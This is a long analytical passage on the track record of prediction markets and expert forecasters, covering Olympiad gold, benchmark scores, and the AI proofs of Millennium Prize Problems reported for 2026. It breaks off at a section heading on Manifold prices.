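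Millions of trades make these numbers look more precise than they are, because all the trades on one event win or lose together. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors were about 50 times larger, and roughly half the variation between slopes turned out to be noise. The bias in political prices remained after the correction and also appeared on Polymarket, where the average political slope was 1.45.

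Science and technology is not one of the six subjects. On Polymarket, 42.5% of markets were in a category called "Other", which mixes technology launches with celebrity news and internet jokes, and Le left it out of the comparison. A correction borrowed from another subject would be unreliable, because Le tried to predict one subject's slopes from the rest and the predictions were poor. Readers therefore can't use this table to work out whether a 20-cent contract on a mathematical proof should cost 8 cents or 21 cents.

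Other work from 2026 covers much shorter periods between price and outcome. Qiu and Qiu's weather study, for instance, stops at 48 hours. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analyses 23 million Kalshi trades on American basketball, baseball and hockey games. Prices matched outcomes well for much of each game, but in the last ten minutes, hockey teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that people holding losing bets overpaid for the other side as a kind of insurance.

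Hindsight may explain part of the hockey result, because the last ten minutes can only be identified after the game ends. If the trailing team equalises, the game goes into overtime, and trades made just before the goal may no longer fall in the last ten minutes. The remaining trades come disproportionately from games with no comeback.

Measuring a forecast's range back from settlement is especially misleading for contracts on breakthroughs, because they can settle years before their deadline. If a contract on a proof before 2030 settles in 2026 because someone finds the proof, a trade from the week before looks like a one-week forecast, although the traders faced a deadline more than three years away. A fair test of long-range prices has to measure the time from each trade to the original deadline.

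### Real money beyond two years

None of these studies measures the calibration of real-money prices more than two years before settlement. Intrade's longest market lasted less than two years. Le's data could include trades made more than two years before settlement, because the Kalshi trades run from July 2021 to December 2025 and the Polymarket trades from March 2023 to December 2025. But Le groups any such trades with those made five weeks before settlement.

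There is even less evidence on markets that pay interest. In February 2026, Maresca noted that no such market with a horizon longer than about a year and a half had settled. Even by early December 2026, a position opened on the day Kalshi began paying interest could have been held for at most 26 months.

A biased price can still be the best forecast available. Maresca cites research that compared 964 polls over five US presidential elections with prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run for research. The market was closer than the polls to the result 74% of the time, and it was clearly more accurate when the vote was over 100 days away. A contract on an AI proof in 2035 has no equivalent polls, so its price has to be compared with other forecasters' predictions.

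### Science claims on the Foresight Exchange

The closest precedent for betting on scientific breakthroughs is the Foresight Exchange, a play-money website of the 1990s and 2000s where players traded claims about unresolved scientific questions. In *The real power of artificial markets*, Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues (2001) concluded that its prices could be trusted "to an extent" because they "strongly correlate with observed outcome frequencies" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Idea futures in Science*).

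This is encouraging, since the players ranked the claims sensibly even with no money at stake. But prices can correlate strongly with outcomes and still be poorly calibrated. If claims priced at 20, 50 and 80 cents came true 5%, 30% and 55% of the time, the correlation would be perfect, but every price would be at least 15 points too high. We also can't tell from a correlation whether a price five years before the deadline was as good as one from the final month.

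### Political forecasts over 25 years

The longest record comes from expert forecasts made outside prediction markets. Old forecasts are usually hard to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that many were too vague to judge and that the data needed to check them sometimes no longer exist.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, had precise questions from the start. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. They scored the answers in 2022 (lower is better):

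| Subject | Average Brier score, specialists | Average Brier score, others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) found that the nuclear specialists' advantage held whatever probability a decision-maker might choose as the threshold for acting.

Tetlock and colleagues also measured the part of the Brier score that comes from poor calibration. It was only 0.002 or 0.003 for every group, which corresponds to a typical gap of about five percentage points between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. The nuclear specialists did better mainly because they were better at telling risky countries from safe ones.

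That is impressive for forecasts reaching 25 years ahead, but the test was fairly easy. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten points, and 65% of the answers were zero. The nuclear questions depended on just three events, the tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea. Some forecasts were also overconfident, which the average doesn't show. When non-specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for specialists.

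Accuracy also fell as forecasts looked further ahead. The Brier score worsened by about 0.002 for each extra year on questions about nuclear weapons and 0.005 on questions about borders. A 25-year forecast therefore scored about 0.04 worse than a 5-year forecast on nuclear weapons and 0.10 worse on borders. Averaging many people's forecasts helped at every horizon, and most at 25 years.

If an event has a 10% chance of happening within five years and the hazard stays constant, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years. Most people who started at 10% or higher raised their forecasts for later deadlines by less than this rule implies. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that they stayed too close to their first number. If traders did the same on any set of questions with successive deadlines, the distant contracts would be too cheap relative to the near ones. Locked-up money has the opposite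 effect, making distant longshots too expensive.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, the specialists gave an average of 5% and the others 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated the scores as if a nuclear war had happened before 2007. In that case the specialists did worse, with an average log score of 3.21 against 2.63 (sign reversed here, so lower is better). Forecasts of breakthroughs have the same problem, because in every year without one, the people who gave it the lowest probability get the best scores.

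## How well did experts and forecasters predict AI's progress up to 2025?

Between 2021 and 2025, most forecasters of AI scored poorly because they gave low probabilities to breakthroughs that then happened, especially in mathematics. Yet some forecasts made a year ahead were almost exactly right.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of their 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the results concerned AI systems' performance in mathematics and on general tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential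 risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
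| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' probabilities implied at most a 2.3% chance that all four results would happen, and the experts' at most 8.6%, because four events can't all happen more often than the least likely one does. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000, but that assumes the results were independent, and better language models drove all of them. Ordinary bad luck could explain the experts' miss more easily than the superforecasters', although the institute singled out these four results because they were surprising.

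In the tournament's first round, some superforecasters seem not to have known that Google's model Minerva had already raised the record on the MATH test from about 7% to 50% at the end of June 2022. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher whose group created the test, suggests that the experts may have looked better simply because they heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second round.

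The experts' lead may also depend on very few people. About 30 superforecasters but only five domain experts answered the tournament's question about artificial general intelligence by 2030, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* If a similar number answered the Olympiad question, one unusually optimistic expert could account for much of the gap between 2.3% and 8.6%.

Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Few of the questions were about AI, and both groups also made mistakes on other topics, such as expecting too much of climate technology.

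Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Members of the educated public did far worse than either the experts or the forecasters.

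Good overall accuracy is therefore a weak reason to trust someone's forecasts of AI. A person who expected little change would have done well on most of the 38 questions and badly on the four in the table.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

Steinhardt had started a similar test a year before the tournament. In August 2021, his group commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with larger payouts for later years.

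Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the forecasters did badly in the first year. They expected the record on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of their probability distributions, so the forecasters were overconfident as well as too pessimistic. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, but slower on one that tests whether systems can resist deliberately misleading images.

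Google published the MATH result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. If the question had closed one day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. A single question can easily make a forecaster look much better or worse than they are.

Hypermind's software also limited how uncertain a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought this limit might explain the miss on MMLU, but was 90% sure that the MATH score would have exceeded his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026 with no such limit. Samotsvety gave about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022.

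AI researchers would probably have done no better. Steinhardt was surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025. Alexander Wei, then one of Steinhardt's doctoral students, predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025). By July 2025, Wei was leading the OpenAI team whose model reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad.

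Forecasts made after Minerva were much better. By June 2023 the MATH record had risen to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had published in July 2022. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt judged the Metaculus community slightly better than himself, and ranked the tournament's AI experts below both, followed by its superforecasters and then Hypermind. Hypermind's forecasters had anticipated the MATH result, but their MMLU forecast was far off for the second time.

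The ranking is shaky because it depends on two benchmarks. The tournament had no questions about 2023, so Steinhardt compared its 2024 forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus instead of with results. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. If the superforecasters had been well calibrated, each chance should have been nearer 5%.

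Metaculus has also analysed its whole record on AI questions and found that its predictions clearly beat naive baselines. In response to a critic who had called its yes-or-no forecasts "near chance", it said this was true only of a small subset of questions. The analysis provides little evidence about forecasts with distant deadlines, because few of those questions could have resolved by then.

### What AI researchers expected

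In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked when each of 39 tasks would become "feasible". *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* defines a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Each researcher answered for four tasks, which produced about 250 estimates per task.

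The researchers expected mathematics to take unusually long. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years*. They gave all but four of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

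The median forecast in 2023 was 27 years, or 2050, but Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in November 2026, three years after the survey. That median still left some chance of an early result. If the yearly chance were constant, an even chance within 27 years would imply about a 7% chance within three. The definition of "feasible" makes the miss slightly worse, because a task becomes feasible before anyone has completed it.

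Researchers' predicted dates also changed a great deal between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, with 21 of the 32 tasks included in both moving earlier. The date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. That date had moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things*.

Some of the change was a reasonable response to new language models. But if a year's news can move the median by 13 years, the earlier forecasts should have been very uncertain, and readers could have inferred little from their median about the chance of a breakthrough by, say, 2030.

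### Forecasts of Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad is useful for comparing forecasters because many of them gave probabilities for the same achievement. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* calls the medals unofficial, but most forecasters accepted the results as gold-level.

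The best-known forecast came from a public disagreement between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records his forecast of less than an 8% chance that AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky's forecast of more than 16%. They bet credibility instead of money, measured in bits with a base-2 log score. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because 16% is twice 8%. If it didn't, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% chance of no gold was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

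Christiano at first thought an AI gold medal at the International Math Olympiad by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He explained on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that gold would most likely come from a specialised theorem prover in a year with a low threshold. He thought a language model was very unlikely to be able to solve hard combinatorics problems.

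Both winning systems were language models, and the threshold that year was high. But neither solved the sixth and hardest problem, which was in combinatorics. Christiano had given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any of the four Olympiads, so he was partly right about what would be difficult.

Here are the main forecasts of gold by 2025, with their log scores:

| Forecaster | Date | Probability | Log score |
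|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | −3.77 |
| Christiano | 2022 | 8% | −2.53 |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | 8.6% | −2.45 |
| Yudkowsky | 2022 | 16% | −1.83 |
| Manifold, after early trades | 2022 | 40% | −0.92 |
| Manifold, days before the contest | July 2025 | 45% | −0.80 |

Manifold's early price looks remarkably good, but it came from very little trading. One person pushed it from 58% to 40% and commented that betting against gold still looked like a good deal at 40%, but would mostly lock up money. This is an example of the no-trade band, even though Manifold uses play money. If more sceptics had been willing to wait, the price would probably have been lower and scored worse.

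By July 2025 the market had about 2,900 traders, so its price of around 45% reflected many more opinions. That price was close to where the market had started three and a half years earlier, although it had swung widely in between, jumping by at least 20 points in July 2024, around the time that Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level. After the 2025 contest, before any lab had announced a result, the price fell to about 26%. It rose above 90% when OpenAI published its score.

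Real-money markets stood at about 30% when Manifold was at 70%, according to a user of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* Another user replied that the money markets probably required an open-source system. Polymarket's contract attracted $1 million in volume from 929 traders, but two particular prize competitions decided its outcome. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* reports that Yes eventually traded at a tenth of a cent, so the contract's price is not a straightforward forecast of gold-level performance.

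Forecasts of the date improved steadily. Mowshowitz quotes a series of median dates for Olympiad gold, probably from Metaculus. The last column below estimates the chance of gold by July 2025 that each median implies, assuming a constant hazard:

| Forecast made | Median date | Implied chance by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 12% |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 26% |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 24% |
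| July 2024 | 2026 | 29% |

The 2021 median was 18 years too late, but it implies a higher probability of gold by 2025 than either tournament group gave a year later. The estimates in the last column may be slightly too high. In late 2021, when the Metaculus median was 2039, the constant-hazard method would have given about 12% for gold by 2025, but the forecasters gave about 8%.

Between July 2021 and July 2022, the median forecast moved 14 years earlier. A mathematician who read Steinhardt's first review remarked that the date had hardly shifted in response to Minerva, so most of the change probably came before Minerva. For the next two years, the implied chance of gold by July 2025 stayed close to one in four.

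Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* had a harder target, because the system had to be open-source. In October 2024, its 281 forecasters had a median of July 2026, with half of the probability between March 2025 and October 2028. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), also on Metaculus, had a median of December 2025 from 21 forecasters. The systems that won gold in July 2025 were neither open-source nor publicly available, so the result didn't show that either forecast was too late.

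Even a specialist writing just before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) had trouble predicting how AI would win gold. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) gave a 70% chance that Google's specialised system AlphaProof would win gold. It gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve one of the two hardest problems, the third and the sixth, or find a qualitatively creative solution. The two language models that won gold both solved the third problem.

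Some of that was luck, because the third problem was unusually easy. More than 15% of the human contestants solved it, the highest share for a third problem in ten years. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve. On this view, the medal depended heavily on which problems the organisers chose, and the chance of gold was probably well below 100% even on the morning of the contest. A market price of 45% could therefore have been reasonable.

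### One-year forecasts for 2025

The forecasts for 2025 that 421 people made around the start of that year were much more accurate. The newsletter AI Digest collected them, and Epoch AI helped to review the results. In this table, the last column divides the improvement that the median forecaster expected by the improvement that occurred:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Share of improvement expected |
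|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

By the same measure, Hypermind's forecasters had expected only 13% of the first year's improvement on MATH. The 2025 forecasters did far better, and they didn't always underestimate progress. On SWE-bench, they expected almost twice the improvement that occurred, partly because companies were working hard to raise their scores on it.

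Among the benchmarks, forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, by 20 percentage points. Few of those who explained their forecasts had extended the existing trend. Many also thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest their models were dangerous.

The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

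The respondents were not typical experts, since AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half expected machines that could outperform people at every task by 2030. Optimism about AI would lead such a group to expect faster progress than the tournament's superforecasters did, but it doesn't seem to explain the better results. Respondents who expected those machines after 2030 did about as well on the one-year questions as those who expected them earlier.

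The close match on FrontierMath, where the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%, also doesn't establish calibration. Testing calibration requires checking how often results fell inside the forecasters' stated ranges, over many benchmarks. A forecaster who confidently predicted 40% on every benchmark in the table would have been almost exactly right about FrontierMath but could still have been badly overconfident.

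### Horizon or type of question?

The forecast dates for Olympiad gold became more accurate as 2025 approached, as expected with a shorter horizon. But the worst benchmark error in the record was in Hypermind's first forecast for MATH, which was made only about ten months ahead.

Experts surveyed in late 2025 made a similar mistake on a hard programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro. Their median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast. However, GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems, and the score could be lower on a later test set.

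The subject of a forecast seems to affect its accuracy at least as much as the horizon does. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, named two tasks in each of five subjects that AI might be able to do by the end of the year, one with about an 80% chance and a harder one with about 20%. Cotra's August review in Planned Obsolescence (2026) found mathematics clearly ahead of the forecasts, and logistics and video roughly on track. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the July Olympiad, which fulfilled the 80% forecast in mathematics. AI had also resolved more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, so Cotra judged that it had, in spirit, surpassed the 20% task of producing a paper worthy of a top journal. But no AI had organised a wedding, another of the 20% tasks.

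This comparison is more informative than one between the tournament and the AI Digest survey because the forecaster and the time horizon were the same throughout. But it reflects only one person's judgement of ten tasks, and Cotra may have chosen harder tasks in some subjects than in others.

The most convincing explanation is that forecasters do well after they have seen the method that will drive the next year's progress, and badly before. The MATH forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 had the same benchmark and horizon. In 2021, when only a few weak models had been tested on MATH, the forecasters missed a jump from 7% to 50%. In 2022, after seeing Minerva's result, Steinhardt and the Metaculus community predicted the next year's score well. FrontierMath fits the same pattern, because OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had raised the record from 2% to 24% shortly before or while people were making their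 forecasts for 2025, so they were predicting how far a known method would go.

A long horizon is still harder because it leaves more time for a new method to appear. If such methods arrive at random, once every two years on average, the chance that at least one appears is 39% within one year and 86% within four. Someone who extends the current trend will therefore often be right about next year but usually wrong about four years from now.

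The form of the question also affects how badly a forecaster scores. A forecaster who expects 62% on Cybench and sees 82% has made a clear but limited error. If the question had been whether any system would exceed 80%, the same person might have answered 10% and received a very poor score. Questions about breakthroughs are nearly always yes-or-no questions like this. Forecasters also have no running score to extrapolate for an unsolved conjecture, since even a nearly finished proof leaves it open.

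## What did markets and experts expect before AI solved the Millennium Prize Problems?

Few forecasters expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026, and it solved two. In the 16 months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, median forecasts for the date of a proof ranged from 9 to 34 years away. Many of these forecasts came from a few dozen people or fewer, and some forecasts contradicted one another.

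### The two proofs

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by finding a case in which the equations break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the proof had passed a check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

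According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI staff heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and then set agents to work on all the open ones. The agents solved Navier–Stokes on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent almost a year on the problem with the help of AI, and Buckmaster complained that OpenAI began only after hearing of their progress.

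OpenAI followed this on 6 October with 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. One concerned a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) nevertheless describes the proof of the full hypothesis six weeks later as a huge surprise. An earlier attempt by Claude had failed to prove the full hypothesis, although Anthropic reported that it raised the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

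Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced their stronger Navier–Stokes result. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

### The forecasts

The largest group of experts to give probabilities was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) recruited 339 AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists and asked them how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one.

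The questions on Metaculus were more varied. *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* accepts a solution by anyone. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is about who will solve the next problem, not when. Another question concerns only when the Riemann hypothesis will be resolved, and Metaculus lists its forecast beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the last Metaculus forecast before the Riemann proof.

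The Manifold market *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* requires a proof that the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises. Another Manifold market, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, uses a Wikipedia list that includes the Riemann hypothesis but not Navier–Stokes. A third, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, separates proofs by people, AI and both together.

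| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 or earlier | Metaculus, 182 | Anyone solves another Millennium problem before 2028 | 58% |
| April 2025 | Manifold, 100 | Clay recognises a proof by anyone before 2030 | 47% |
| July 2025 | Metaculus, 65 | Date of a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis | April 2044 |
| July 2025 | Manifold, 173 | AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | 31% |
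| 2025 | LEAP, panel of 339 | AI solves one or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 21 | Date for Riemann, in a question on all six open problems | December 2059 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 61 | Date when anyone solves the next problem | September 2031 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 230 | AI solves the next problem, whenever that is | 38% |
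| June 2026 | Metaculus, 17 | Date when AI solves one independently, with journal publication | December 2035 |
| June 2026 | Manifold, 31 | AI solves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | 21% |
| June 2026 | Kalshi | Clay announces a prize before 2027 | 3% |
| November 2026 | Metaculus | Date for Riemann, just before the proof | About 2035 |

A median date decades away can express a similar belief to a probability of 10%, even though it looks like a much worse miss. Assuming a constant hazard rate, a median of April 2044 gives about a 5% chance of a resolution between July 2025 and the day of the proof. The median of December 2059 gives about a 2% chance for the year after November 2025. These forecasts were poor, but describing the second as "33 years too late" makes it sound as if the forecasters had ruled out an early proof.

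The most accurate number in the table is the 58% for a solution before 2028. Metaculus had already closed that question to new forecasts by January 2025, so the number reflected earlier opinion. In November 2025, Metaculus users who forecast the date of the next solution gave only a 25% chance that it would arrive before October 2028. Most of the difference presumably comes from who answered and when. The 58% is weak evidence that Metaculus foresaw the events of 2026, because the forecast on its open question was 2031.

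### Two questions about the Riemann hypothesis

The 2059 and April 2044 forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis come from different Metaculus questions. The 2059 date is from a question in which 21 people forecast all six open Millennium problems, including P versus NP (2072) and Yang–Mills (2052). The 2044 date is from 65 people who answered a question about the Riemann hypothesis alone.

These dates come from two different questions, so they do not show forecasters moving from 2059 to the 2040s to 2035 within a year. Mowshowitz reports that the forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026, which fits the dedicated question and not the list of six. On the dedicated question, the median therefore hardly changed between July 2025 and July 2026, then moved about a decade earlier in the four months that included the Navier–Stokes result and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

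Both questions describe the same event, so the 15-year gap between them reflects disagreement among small groups of forecasters more than it reflects anything about mathematics. The dedicated question deserves more weight because it had three times as many forecasters. Its answers were still very spread out, with half the probability between June 2030 and February 2075, a quarter earlier and a quarter later.

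The miss looks smaller when judged by the forecasters' 25% chance of a proof by June 2030. That forecast implies a hazard of nearly 6% a year, or about an 8% chance of a proof by 20 November 2026. The median implies only 5%, because the forecasters thought early and very late proofs were both more likely than a constant hazard based on the median allows. An event with a 5–8% chance is unwelcome for a forecaster but not astonishing.

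The forecast of about 2035 is harder to interpret because, as Mowshowitz points out, many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date. Those who were paying attention probably expected a proof somewhat sooner. Even so, a median in mid-2035 implies a chance of about 1% for the remaining weeks of 2026, so nobody could have read the forecast as a warning that the proof was days away.

Claude gave a far lower probability, 0.05% within 40 days, in an exchange that Peter Wildeford posted and Mowshowitz reproduces. It called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A forecast of 0.05% gets a log score of −7.6 if the event happens, compared with −4.7 for the roughly 1% implied by Metaculus. Claude later identified its largest mistake as ignoring the fact that someone had asked the question, since people tend to ask about a proof in the next 40 days when they have heard something.

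### AI working alone

Metaculus had a stricter question about AI, which required a system to operate independently and a mathematics journal to publish its proof after peer review. The forecast moved a good deal over the years, though not in the direction that events might suggest:

| Date | Median | Chance before 2030 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | December 2033 | 39.3% | 14 |
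| July 2025 | July 2036 | 27.8% | 16 |
| August 2025 | August 2035 | 26.8% | 18 |
| November 2025 | June 2035 | At least 25% | 20 |
| June 2026 | December 2035 | 26.5% | 17 |

During the first half of 2025, the median shifted later by more than two and a half years. With 14 forecasters, a couple of new ones can shift the median that much without anybody changing their mind. The median then stayed in 2035 or 2036, even though AI won Olympiad gold in July 2025 and solved increasingly difficult problems in the following months.

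The figures for June 2026 may be older than their date. The number of forecasters fell from 20 to 17, which would be unusual unless people had withdrawn. That count is exactly between those for July and August 2025, and the median is also between the medians for those months. If June's figures date from the summer of 2025, the forecast from November 2025, only seven months earlier, is the best guide to what this group thought. Either way, the forecasters gave AI roughly a one-in-four chance before 2030.

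That answer fits poorly with two other Metaculus forecasts from November 2025. One implies about a 36% chance that someone or something solves the next problem before 2030, if the probability rises steadily between the published quartile and median. The other gave AI working alone about a 27% chance of solving one by then, so AI would account for roughly three-quarters of the cases in which a problem is solved before 2030. But the 230 people who forecast the next solver gave AI only a 38% chance overall. Subtracting the 27 points before 2030 leaves 11 points for the 64% of cases in which the next solution comes later, so AI would find only about one in six of those.

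Hardly anyone believes that AI will become less likely to beat human mathematicians over time. The calculation ignores cases in which people solve one problem and AI another before 2030, but such cases can't explain much of the gap. More likely, three groups of different sizes answered three questions at different times, and nobody had a reason to compare the results, because people can't profit from correcting an inconsistency on a site without trading.

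The 38% forecast had also barely changed. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* stood at 40%, with 223 forecasters, half of whom answered between 20% and 65%. Seven more people forecast over the next 11 months. If Navier–Stokes counts as solved by AI, the 38% forecast would get a log score of −0.97, somewhat worse than the −0.69 for answering 50%.

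### The expert panel

LEAP's question is probably the cleanest test of the experts' forecasts. Both proofs qualify under its wording, whether the AI worked alone or provided substantial assistance. The median expert gave such a proof a 10% chance by 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of −2.30.

The experts' probability rose from 10% by 2027 to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If no solution had been found yet, the chance of one in a given year was therefore about 4% between 2027 and 2030 and about 7% over the following decade. This suggests that they expected the chance of a solution to increase as AI improved, with most of the increase in the 2030s. On these figures, they gave AI an even chance by around 2037. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had given 2050 for AI solving such a problem, although the expert panel's wording was easier to satisfy.

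The experts disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues found that a quarter of them gave more than an 81% chance by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. If a solution is equally likely each year until one is found, an expert at 81% would have given about 22% by the end of 2027, and an expert at 30% about 5%. This assumption slightly overstates the early chances, since it gives the median expert 13% for 2027 instead of 10%. So even most of the optimists probably thought a solution by then was unlikely.

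Many of the panel's members were economists or policy specialists, but a panel made up entirely of AI scientists would probably have given a similar answer. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts across their questions. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts and expected slightly less progress where they disagreed.

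The LEAP experts were also more cautious than the few forecasters on Metaculus, putting the probability at 20% by 2030, compared with about 27% on Metaculus. LEAP's probability should have been higher, because any solution that met the Metaculus conditions for AI working alone would also meet LEAP's. In this case, a small group of volunteers did better than a large panel of specialists, perhaps because people who choose to forecast an AI solution to a Millennium problem tend to be those who think it is coming.

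### Contradictory prices on Manifold

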